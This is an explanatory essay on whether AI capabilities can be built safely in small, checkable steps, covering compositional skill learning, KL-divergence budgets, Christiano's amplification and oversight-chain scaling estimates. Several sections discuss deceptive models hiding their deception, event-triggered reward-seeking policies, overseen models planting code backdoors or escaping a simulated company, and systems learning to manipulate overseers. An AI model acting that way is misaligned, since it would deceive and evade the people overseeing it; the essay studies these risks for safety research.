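# Building Complex AI Capabilities from Simpler Ones in Small Steps

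## Skills, composition and the small-steps requirement

In several AI safety proposals, developers build a complex capability from simpler ones through a series of changes, each small enough for someone to check. Whether that is possible depends partly on how neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, acquire complex skills.

Suppose f reverses a string and g appends a string's first letter to its end. Then g("cab") = "cabc", so f(g("cab")) = "cbac". In the other order, f("cab") = "bac", so g(f("cab")) = "bacb". A system that applies each of f and g on its own correctly to every string can still get f(g("cab")) wrong, because it must also apply the inner function first, store the result "cabc", and then apply f to "cabc" rather than "cab".

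In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues defined a skill as the ability to infer the output of a string function f(x) given x. They chose an artificial task because it let them set the difficulty precisely and made it less likely that the answers were already in the model's training data.

An atomic skill is one that a study treats as a single unit, such as applying one string function. A composite task requires several atomic skills, with the output of one feeding another. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) writes a composite string task as a chain, xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁), where x₀ is the starting string and each function takes the previous result. For example, x₀ could be "cab", x₁ "cabc" and x₂ "cbac".

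The same work has a library of 21 functions. Allowing repeats, they form 441 ordered pairs, 194,481 chains of four and more than four million chains of five. This growth is the main reason composition matters. No one can teach four million tasks separately, but a learner with the 21 functions and a general way of chaining them would need no further teaching. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues more generally that because composite tasks are exponential in number, the workable approach is to learn basic skills from simple examples and learn how to combine them from a few composite ones.

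Some composite tasks branch instead of forming a single chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second needs the first one's output. The task f(g("cab")) is a path with two nodes. An expression such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), from *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), has two branches that meet, so the solver must keep the result of one branch while working out the other.

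A correct answer does not show how a system produced it. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem through the philosophy of language, where the compositionality principle holds that an expression's meaning is determined by its parts and how they combine. The paper retells the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred unrelated facts, one per sentence, and the two would be indistinguishable on those sentences. To tell them apart, Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others. Machine-learning researchers test for compositional generalisation in much the same way, by checking whether a system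 succeeds on combinations of known skills that were absent from its training.

### What counts as atomic

No skill is inherently atomic. Reversing a string is one unit in the example above, but a programmer could break it into a loop that moves one letter at a time. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026), which describes a skill system for AI agents that produce text and images, treats generating an image as atomic, but not producing a poster, which also requires assembling a layout. In robotics, *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) starts from actions such as "Pick" and "Place". *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) adopts Ma and colleagues' list of five atomic coding skills, which includes code editing and code review, though most programmers would regard these as large and varied jobs.

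The choice can also change what an experiment appears to show. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* counts 24 string functions and ten "routing mechanisms" (ways of passing results between functions) as atomic. By that count, a model that can apply f and g but cannot chain them lacks one of the atomic parts. Yuan and colleagues define a skill as the ability to apply a function, so under their definition the same model has both skills but fails to combine them.

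Something built from parts at one level can serve as a single part at the next. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* gives the standard example from computer engineering: designers combine logic gates into a circuit that adds numbers, then use the adder as a building block without thinking about the gates again. The robotics system likewise groups a sequence of atomic skills into a "meta skill", which the planner handles as a single skill and which expands back into its parts when the robot moves. The number of new skills therefore depends on the level at which they are counted, and a claim that a system advanced by only one skill means little unless it specifies the level.

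### The requirement

A transform is a change that turns one system, policy or set of skills into the next one in a chain. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Transforms vary widely. Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) describes a procedure that produces a better policy by using a weak one many times. In his example, a question-answering system cannot answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it simpler questions, learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is more soluble. The person and the system together make up the stronger policy. In Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability*, the transform is a pull request, a proposed edit to ordinary program code that reviewers read before accepting it.

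Step size is how much a transform adds to what was there before, under a stated measure. The small-steps requirement is then the demand that developers reach a capability by a chain of systems M₀, M₁, ..., Mₙ in which

Mᵢ = Tᵢ(Mᵢ₋₁) and size(Tᵢ) ≤ b, for every i from 1 to n.

Here Tᵢ is the i-th transform and b is a bound that is constant along the chain. The bound limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so Mₙ may end up very far from M₀. The idea has no settled name, and "small-steps requirement" is only a description.

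A chain for the string functions f and g might start with M₀, which can apply neither. M₁ can apply f, M₂ can apply f and g, and M₃ can apply either one to the other's output. The step from M₂ to M₃ is hard to measure. It adds no new string function, so its size is zero if we count functions. But if the system already knew all 21 functions in the library above, learning to chain any two of them would add 441 tasks at once. A safety reviewer has to choose which count to use as the measure of step size, and the choice matters a great deal because the same step can be small by one count and large by the other.

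Existing proposals meet this description to different degrees. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes close. It proposes a series of releases, each chosen by the developer to make the next one safe to build, and a fixed set of safety properties that must hold in every release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components, a related aim that concerns the parts of a finished system more than the sequence of steps that produced it.

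### How language models learn and answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one on a task, developers need a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the network performs the task.

Gradient descent is the usual way to turn that signal into better weights. It computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is a small number that sets how far to move. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Each update changes the weights only slightly, but this does not guarantee that the model's skills also change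 only slightly.

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. It passes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions, which in a language model are usually the earlier ones.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and in a language model it produces one token. The model then adds that token to its input and runs again. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, each pass allows only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model that must answer f(g("cab")) immediately can't write down the intermediate result "cabc", so it has to carry out any equivalent step inside its layers.

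A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. If the model first writes "cabc", later passes can read it like any other text, so the model can solve a two-step problem one step at a time.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce example outputs. It normally follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For the string task, a developer might supply solutions that show "cabc" and then "cbac", and use gradient descent to make the model more likely to write exactly those tokens.

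Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the successful ones. The model might try f(g("cab")) eight times. A checking program awards 1 for "cbac" and 0 for anything else, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward can ignore the intermediate steps, as in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, where it depends only on the final string. With this kind of reward, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

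Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 96% for k = 64. Researchers therefore compare pass@k before and after RL to judge whether training gave the model a new ability or made it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do.

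### Three claims that are easily run together

"Complex capabilities come from simpler ones" can be advice to developers, a statement about which chains of capabilities exist, or a prediction about what networks learn. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The advice to developers is to build capabilities in steps small enough for people to check. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes modest amplification as an intuitively safe way to increase what a system can do, but warns that it probably preserves safety only up to a point. It draws a comparison with the human mind. It is hard to predict what a sudden hundredfold speed-up would do to a person, while a gradual one is a different case. Even if this reasoning is right, small steps may not lead all the way to the capabilities people want.

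That doubt is about whether a chain to the target exists for a given starting system, bound and set of permitted transforms. The claim that one exists is trivial if the permitted steps are small enough and nothing else constrains them, since anyone could turn one network into another of the same shape by changing one weight at a time. It becomes substantive when every intermediate system must be something a reviewer can understand or certify. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a formal model in which some capabilities are forbidden, and finds that certain permitted goals may be "structurally unsafe", meaning that every path to them runs through a forbidden capability. Segerie and Gédéon's plan relies on splitting a complex neural network into isolated parts that people can review, and they acknowledge that this "may not necessarily hold".

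The prediction that networks trained on the parts acquire the whole looks false in its simplest form, at least for the models researchers have tested. *OMEGA* (2025) reports RL experiments in which models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but, in almost all cases, failed on problems that needed two of them together. He and colleagues trained models of four to eight billion weights, small by current standards, on single operations such as inserting an item into a list, and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to sequences of operations. There is better support for a weaker form of the prediction, in which training also includes some simple compositions. Yuan and colleagues report that RL on atomic string skills alone does not teach a model to compose them, but RL on even simple compositions gives it a skill that extends to harder ones. *Select and Improve*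 (2026) found no improvement from RL unless the earlier fine-tuning had already included some compositions, so how much training on compositions a model needs, and at what stage, remains in dispute.

These failures are not evidence against the existence of a chain, because a developer can make training on compositions a separate transform, the step from M₂ to M₃, and check the result. Success on the prediction would only partly support the advice, because a network that began chaining its 21 functions without any training on chains would have gained hundreds of abilities in a step that no reviewer had examined.

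## The safety argument for small, checkable steps

The argument for small steps works like a proof by induction. People establish a property for the first system, then show that each change preserves it. It has four premises:

1. The first system is simple enough for people to trust.
2. People can check a change to a trusted system if the change is small enough.
3. A checked change to a trusted system yields another trusted system.
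4. The chain of changes reaches a useful capability.

If the first three hold, every system in the chain deserves trust, however long the chain is. The fourth rules out a chain that stays safe only because its systems never become more capable.

Here, "trusted" has the narrow meaning used in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). People can rely on a trusted policy to avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry them, even if it has other faults.

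When each step is small, reviewers need to examine only what changed. There may also be no safe way to skip the intermediate systems. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Hubinger claims that nobody can verify a finished model's safety without access to its training process, even with arbitrarily good tools for looking inside it, because a deceptive model could have used cryptography to hide its deception. If he is right, a reviewer who sees only M₅₀ is less able to judge its safety than one who watched it develop from M₀.

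### A first system to trust

A pocket calculator is easy to trust, but building complex capabilities from one would take a great many steps. Starting from a more capable system would take fewer, but trusting that system is harder to justify.

Christiano's amplification scheme starts from agents that imitate people. Yudkowsky objected to this starting point in a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies inserted. He argues that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose moves a scholar could not tell from a particular master's than to build one that beats the master. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and its developers would need some other way to make it safe before amplification began.

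Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he does not depend on it. His first agents may be far less competent than people, provided they do no "problematic optimization", his term for internally pursuing results that cause trouble. Not needing human-level competence makes the first system easier to build, but someone still has to establish that it is not internally pursuing such results.

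Developers who build on a pre-trained language model still face this difficulty. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap the AI company Conjecture wrote in late 2024, argues that they can't know everything already in the model and that reverse engineering it looks hopeless.

### Small by one measure, large by another

One way to keep changes small is to set a budget for how far each new policy may diverge from one that people know to be safe. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If β is the safe policy, π the new one and a an action,

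KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), summed over all actions.

This is the average amount of evidence an observer watching π would gather that the actions come from π rather than β. Developers commonly use it as a penalty when training language models with RL. It is appealing for safety because the logarithm becomes very large when π often does something that β, the safe policy, almost never does. Penalizing it should therefore keep outcomes that are very unlikely under β unlikely under π.

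One objection, raised in an online discussion of AI safety, is that such a budget works against an attacker who changes the policy at random but not against one who optimises. Every safe policy may have an unsafe one within a modest divergence, because changing a small part of a policy can be enough to make it dangerous.

Suppose a situation arises in one conversation in 10,000, and the safe policy responds to it with a harmful action one time in 1,000. A new policy always takes the harmful action in that situation and is otherwise identical. Its divergence from the safe policy in that situation is log 1,000, or about 6.9 with natural logarithms, but averaged over all conversations it is only 0.0007. A random change of that size would almost never produce the new policy, but a training process that happened to reward the harmful action would lead directly to it.

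Averaging is part of the problem, so Cohen and colleagues instead measure the divergence under the worst possible sequence of observations. They then prove that the budget can still fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. Such an imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how those people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant with an added clause that says to maximise reward once some event E happens. If E has never happened, no data can distinguish the two, so the variant has less weight only because its program is longer, with the weight halving for each added bit. If the clause takes n bits, a policy that follows it diverges from the imitator by at most about n bits over its whole remaining life. This bound doesn't depend on how well the people behaved. More data helps only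 by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

Nobody can compute this ideal imitator, so it is uncertain how well the theorem applies to real models. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with RL, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base policy, and found that it exploited the probability the base model assigns to simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that 2024 systems were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

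They propose changing the base policy rather than replacing KL. By their analysis, total variation distance, which compares the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes, would do badly even if the imitation were perfect. Their proposed base policy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but it is intractable, and they had no way to test it.

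Another weakness of a per-step budget is that KL divergences do not simply add up along a chain. Cohen and colleagues show that two policies can each be arbitrarily close to a third while the divergence between them is infinite. Suppose three successive systems in a chain take a harmful action in one case in a million, one in a hundred and one in ten. The two steps have divergences of about 0.08 and 0.14, but the divergence of the last system from the first is 1.06, more than four times their sum. Reviewers could compare every system with M₀ instead, but then the budget would limit how far the whole chain can go.

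*ARMOR* (2026), a study of the stability of RL for language models, measures divergence from the best model so far. When it instead penalised divergence from the original base model, performance deteriorated quickly. *ARMOR* also points out that KL divergence, in the direction it uses, penalises outputs that used to be unlikely but not the loss of valid old ones. If a model included a safety warning in 10% of its answers and then stopped, with its other answers in the same proportions as before, the divergence would be only about 0.1.

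### What reviewers can establish

A small change can still be hard to check. In his comment, Hubinger cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. This holds even if only one line of a program has changed. But he adds that reviewers may be able to check a feature of the mechanism that implies the behaviour. For example, a program that has no way to reach a network cannot send messages over one. So it helps if a step is readable as well as small.

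Yudkowsky describes a related gap between checking that a program does X and checking that it does only X. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube. It is much harder to check that the program doesn't also transmit mobile-phone signals by varying the computer's memory activity. Christiano proposes having a smarter agent do the checking, with some access to the weaker agent's reasoning. He also proposes searching for situations where the weaker agent is especially likely to cause harm. He considers both problems hard and says that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

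In a 2025 post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, an AI developer, a researcher hypothesises that if an early AGI (a system with broadly human-level abilities) is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. That would be enough for a developer to catch disasters and change course, but the induction needs the stronger claim that a system that passes every known test is safe to build on for the rest of the chain.

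### Trusted parts and untrusted wholes

Two changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. One pull request might let a program read private files, and another might let it send its logs to an outside server. A reviewer could reasonably approve either one, but together they could let the program leak private data.

Yudkowsky's objection to amplification is a general form of this. He argues that an agent's good intentions extend only to what that agent understands. If good people each operate one element of a computer by following simple rules, their goodness does not pass to the program the computer runs, because none of them knows what the program is doing. He compares them to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who manipulates Chinese characters by following written rules but doesn't understand Chinese. The room can hold a conversation, but the man can't use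 it to order the food he likes.

Christiano replies that he never meant to argue that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan is to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

Yudkowsky doubts that the combining step can work for hard problems. His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He considers a large group of copies of an agent that starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops running. To invent the method, he argues, the copies would have to carry out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood, and their good intentions would not control what it did. Christiano proposed settling the question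 with experiments on simpler tasks, since inventing algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He traced the disagreement to different views about how far people can divide up intellectual work.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about what happens if the group itself starts to optimise. Yudkowsky expects that a large system trained to win the approval of its weaker members would learn to manipulate them. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without such optimisation.

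Yudkowsky and Christiano also discuss copying errors, since each round trains a new agent to imitate the group imperfectly. Yudkowsky argues that safety depends on the kind of error. He thinks a copy would probably be safe if it differed from a trustworthy person only in being slightly less intelligent, but a copy that merely passes for that person in conversation offers no protection against anything a human can't detect. Christiano accepts that the copies will make many mistakes, and relies on his checking methods to ensure that harmful optimisation isn't one of them.

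So neither man defends the third premise as a general rule. A conditional version remains, in which trust passes along the chain if reviewers examine the combined system at each step and find no harmful optimisation in it. This version again depends mostly on checking, and reviewers have to check a whole system that grows at every step, although the approach originally appealed because they could look at the change alone.

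### How small errors accumulate

Even good checks sometimes fail. If each of 50 steps preserves the wanted property with independent probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To reach 0.99 for the whole chain, each step would need a probability of about 0.9998, or roughly one failure in 5,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, a 1% failure rate per step means the chance that a chain has no failures can be anywhere from 0.50, if no two failures ever occur in the same chain, to 0.99, if they always occur together. Failures with a common cause, such as a blind spot in the review method, bring that chance closer to 0.99. But a blind spot would also make it hard to know that the failure rate was 1%.

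Making the steps smaller helps only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size. Suppose developers split each of the 50 steps in half, making 100. If halving a step halves its risk, the chance of complete success stays at about 0.61. If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, the chance rises to 0.78. If every review carries a 1% risk however small the change, the chance drops to 0.37.

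*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models this trade-off quantitatively. It treats oversight as a contest between a Guard, the trusted overseer, and a usually stronger Houdini that tries to defeat it. Language models played both roles in four games, and each model received separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. In Elo, the scoring system from chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

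The model of an oversight chain divides the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final system into n equal steps. If a Guard wins, the system it oversaw becomes the next Guard. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so the model multiplies the n Guards' probabilities of winning to get the chain's probability of success.

Under their formula, more steps are not always better. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and a Guard has an 800-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. The chain then succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 83% with two and 88% with five, but only 78% with 20 and 35% with 100. Smaller gaps make the Guard more likely to win each contest, but even against an equally able Houdini it loses about 1% of the time, and a long chain repeats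 that risk many times.

In versions of the model where both roles gain equally from general ability, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap. It approaches one step for about every 174 points of the gap as the Guard's advantage becomes very large. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best, and dividing the gap only gives the Houdini more chances to win.

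For the four games, the model gives these estimates at a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseen model tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden from five villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
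| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulation | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall as the gap between the overseer and the overseen model widens. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than the models they oversee, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the overseen model gains more, so two steps are best for middle-sized gaps and one step is best for larger ones.

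These are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results for chains of steps by assuming that the steps are independent. They told the Houdinis to deceive, and they admit that a game about escaping is very different from a real escape. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis succeeded barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure evidently depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger systems. The model also makes the overseer weaker than the system it checks, whereas Christiano wants it to be stronger. The model's main lesson does not depend on the exact figures, though. Whether many small steps are safer than a few large ones depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable.

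### Two attempts to build this way

In ordinary large-scale training, nobody can read a weight update to learn what it changed, so developers mostly test the resulting model's behavior. Two proposals try to make the changes readable.

In Constructability, the proposal by Segerie and Gédéon, language models write an AI system as ordinary code, one pull request at a time. Other language models review each request, automatic tests run on the separate modules, and people audit the result before it is deployed. The version history records when and why each feature was added. The system does no further learning after the audit.

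The approach aims to secure the first premise by starting from plain code, but Segerie and Gédéon can't guarantee the safety of the model that would write the changes. They expect to need a very powerful coding model, which only deep learning can currently provide, so they would confine it to a laboratory. Reviewers would then face something like the Backdoor Code game. Segerie and Gédéon assume, as a working hypothesis, that the model isn't deeply deceptive, and they call their case for safety weaker than their case for feasibility.

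Their prototype recognises one class of photographs, mostly of daisies. Small networks detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, and further networks combine the results. The flower-head detector, which combines the petal and disk detectors, reached 85% accuracy. The complete system reached 76% on a set where half the pictures belonged to the class, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of about 1,000 weights. The researchers could replace the petal detector with one they had trained separately, without a noticeable loss in performance. This is evidence that a reviewer could examine or repair one part at a time. But the parts are still trained networks, and the researchers had to sort the image segments by hand because language models did it unreliably.

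Supporters' best precedent for growing capabilities in plain code is the chess program Stockfish. It gained more than 700 Elo points over several years while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, and automatic tests checked each proposed change. But chess results show precisely whether a change helped, and few of the tasks people want AI to do have a similar measure.

Conjecture keeps a language model at the centre and tries to put new abilities into readable programs around it. When the company wrote its five-phase roadmap, it had a platform called tactics.dev for running these programs and a programming language called CTAC, which it described as an early proof of concept. The later phases were, to varying degrees, still plans.

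One of these phases builds on Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. Since each program is ordinary code, people can read it before it runs. Conjecture also points to a problem with Voyager, which accumulated narrow skills, such as catching exactly five fish or mining five pieces of coal, alongside sensible ones such as crafting a chest. A library of programs can become hard to manage even when each one is short and easy to read.

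Some abilities, such as a writing style, are hard to express in code. To teach these, Conjecture wants to replace bulk training with "deliberate teaching", in which developers add one piece of knowledge, check how the model absorbed and generalised it, and undo the change if it had unintended effects. Ideally, developers would start with an "empty" language model that has learned patterns but no facts, which would also address the company's worry about what pre-trained models already contain. Conjecture found such a model too expensive to build and worked on fine-tuning existing ones instead. It claimed significant progress on this research, which it called highly speculative, but gave no experimental results.

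## Whether a chain of small steps reaches every capability

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the chain reaches useful capabilities, which it might not do even if trust survived every step. Christiano's capability amplification is a good test of this premise because he defined exactly what it would mean for a chain to fall short.

Amplification uses a policy A many times to implement a better policy, A⁺. In Christiano's illustration, A takes one second per task, and A⁺ is whatever a person produces in a day by questioning many copies of A, using other tools, or thinking. A⁺ can be very wasteful because it only has to be better than A.

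In the salt and sugar example, the person first asks A how to quantify solubility and learns from the answer which two amounts to ask for. The person plans the questions and compares the amounts, using a definition and two facts from A. Developers could then train a fast policy to imitate A⁺. If that works, comparing two solubilities becomes a single step, which the person can use in the next round to answer a longer question, such as how to separate a mixture of two powders.

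Ought, a research organisation, describes two ways of arranging such work in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In iteration, a person H tackles problem x in several short sessions, each starting from the previous session's partial answer. With three sessions this is

f(x) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the number is how many calls remain. In recursion, each copy of H can pass parts of the problem to further copies, which can do the same. The salt and sugar example is a recursion one level deep.

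### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's definition of reachability needs a class of policies 𝒜 and an ordering ⪰. The class contains the policies that developers can run efficiently, for example everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A ⪰ B means that we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that we think might arise in practice. A policy C is then reachable from A if either

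- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A policy C is reachable from a policy A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜 from A to C in which amplifying each one gives something at least as good as the next. Christiano wants as many policies as possible to be reachable from the trivial policy ∅, which never does anything. Amplifying ∅ gives whatever a person can do in a day without its help.

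The ordering is only partial. If one policy is better at chess and another at law, neither is at least as good as the other. Christiano describes each policy in the chain as "no better than" the amplification of the one before, and a commenter on his proposal pointed out that the partial ordering affects how to read this phrase. It has to mean that the amplified policy is at least as good as the next one. If it meant only that the next one is not strictly better, a chain could go from the chess policy to the law policy even if amplification added no skill at law.

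The same commenter considered a simpler definition, in which C is reachable from A if repeatedly amplifying A eventually gives something at least as good as C. That relation is not transitive. B could be reachable from A, and C from B, without C being reachable from A, because a better policy does not always give a better result when amplified. Suppose A⁺ writes long, careful answers and B writes short ones that are slightly worse. A person can read many more of B's answers in a day, so B⁺ may do things that A⁺⁺ cannot. Christiano's definition avoids the problem by taking the transitive closure of the relation A⁺ ⪰ C, so it counts anything reachable by a series of permitted steps. However, someone has to find the right intermediate policy, which may be worse than the best one available. Another commenter doubted that there is any tractable way to do so.

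An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and a higher set 𝓗 such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never gives something at least as good as a policy in 𝓗. If A is in 𝓛 and C is in 𝓗, no chain can connect A to C, because one of its links would have to cross from 𝓛 to 𝓗. Conversely, if C is not reachable from A, we can construct an obstruction by letting 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from it, and letting 𝓗 contain the rest. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave something at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable from A and would therefore belong in 𝓛. This argument needs transitivity, which is why the commenter's point matters.

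There is an obstruction whenever a capability is out of reach. Christiano suggested looking both for better ways to amplify and for obstructions that defeat them, until the two match.

### Two candidate obstructions

Christiano can prove one obstruction. Suppose his brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value of f is to read him the string at one bit per second and hear his answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, he can hear at most N bits, which is 86,400 for a one-day procedure. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that anyone could implement given the values of f for strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 combines that policy with Christiano's own contribution, and both need only those values, so the result is also in 𝓛. Starting from a policy in 𝓛, no number of rounds will produce f for a string of N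 + 1 bits.

A two-day limit would only move the barrier. Making the steps smaller would not help either, because the missing information never enters the chain.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is random bits, any other random bits would work equally well. If it contains facts about what a person values that would take more than a day to draw out, Christiano thinks a system could manage without them, since it would still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes and stay in control. He considers it worst if f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without that information could lose to a rival that has it.

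Christiano's other candidate is a puzzle: could an unlimited supply of workers, who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus, write a very good textbook on general relativity? The natural approach requires at least one worker to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach them the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many workers, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano doesn't prove that this is impossible, and says only that it "sounds like a hard problem".

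In this case all the information is available, but no single worker has time to absorb enough of it. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of workers who must invent Hessian-free optimisation. In the critique MIRI published, he goes further and doubts that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had little time.

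Each round of amplification is a simple computation that uses the person and the previous policy, which was itself built from the person and the policy before that. Unwinding the rounds leaves a large computation made only of copies of the person. Christiano says that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence of policies converges to a fixed policy Ω, the limit of the process. Nobody could compute Ω, but the process can't reach any capability that Ω lacks. Whether one-day workers can write the textbook therefore depends on how well people can divide up thinking, not on how any network learns.

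Many problems, such as manufacturing on a production line, divide well into smaller parts. But a scheme that keeps dividing every part can fail if even one essential part does not divide.

### The precedent of AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes it as a loop between a fast policy and a slow one. The program learns a function p, which predicts the move it will eventually choose, and a function v, which predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses p and v to explore possible continuations of the game. The search usually finds a better move than p alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's result directly, without the 1,600 steps. The next search uses the improved p and finds even better moves.

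In Christiano's terms, p and v together are the policy A, and the search is the amplification. The loop took the program from random to superhuman play without learning from human games, so at least one long chain of this kind exists.

Yudkowsky objects that the precedent leaves out the role of the rules of Go, which determine who has won however much p changes. This result keeps correcting the program. He imagines a different Go program, a network that chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for more cycles. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 cycles, runs the second network for another 200 cycles, trains again, and so on. If the original network stops improving after some number of cycles, the chain stops improving there too, because nothing outside the loop measures whether the moves are getting better. Yudkowsky concludes that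 amplification can go only as far as the original network would go if it ran without limit.

Christiano accepts that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he does not see this as a strong objection because he expects people's thinking to converge on good enough answers. The two therefore agree on what the limit is but disagree about how high it is. In Go, a search with unlimited time would play perfectly, since the rules eventually settle every position. Nobody has a comparable result about people thinking in one-day shifts.

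Commenters on Christiano's essay raise another difference between AlphaGo Zero and amplification. Someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the program gets a useful signal from the start of training. A group of copies that answer one another's questions has no comparable signal. One commenter concedes in a reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and adds that this was part of the motivation for testing amplification by experiment.

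### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a transformer on five small algorithmic tasks without ever showing it a correct answer to the full problem. The network learned instead from answers that combined its own answers to easier subquestions. A hand-written program, rather than a person, divided each question and combined the answers.

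| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of a shuffle of 64 items? | Apply half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
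| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64? | Find the first point on the path, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill in one blank with 0 and with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

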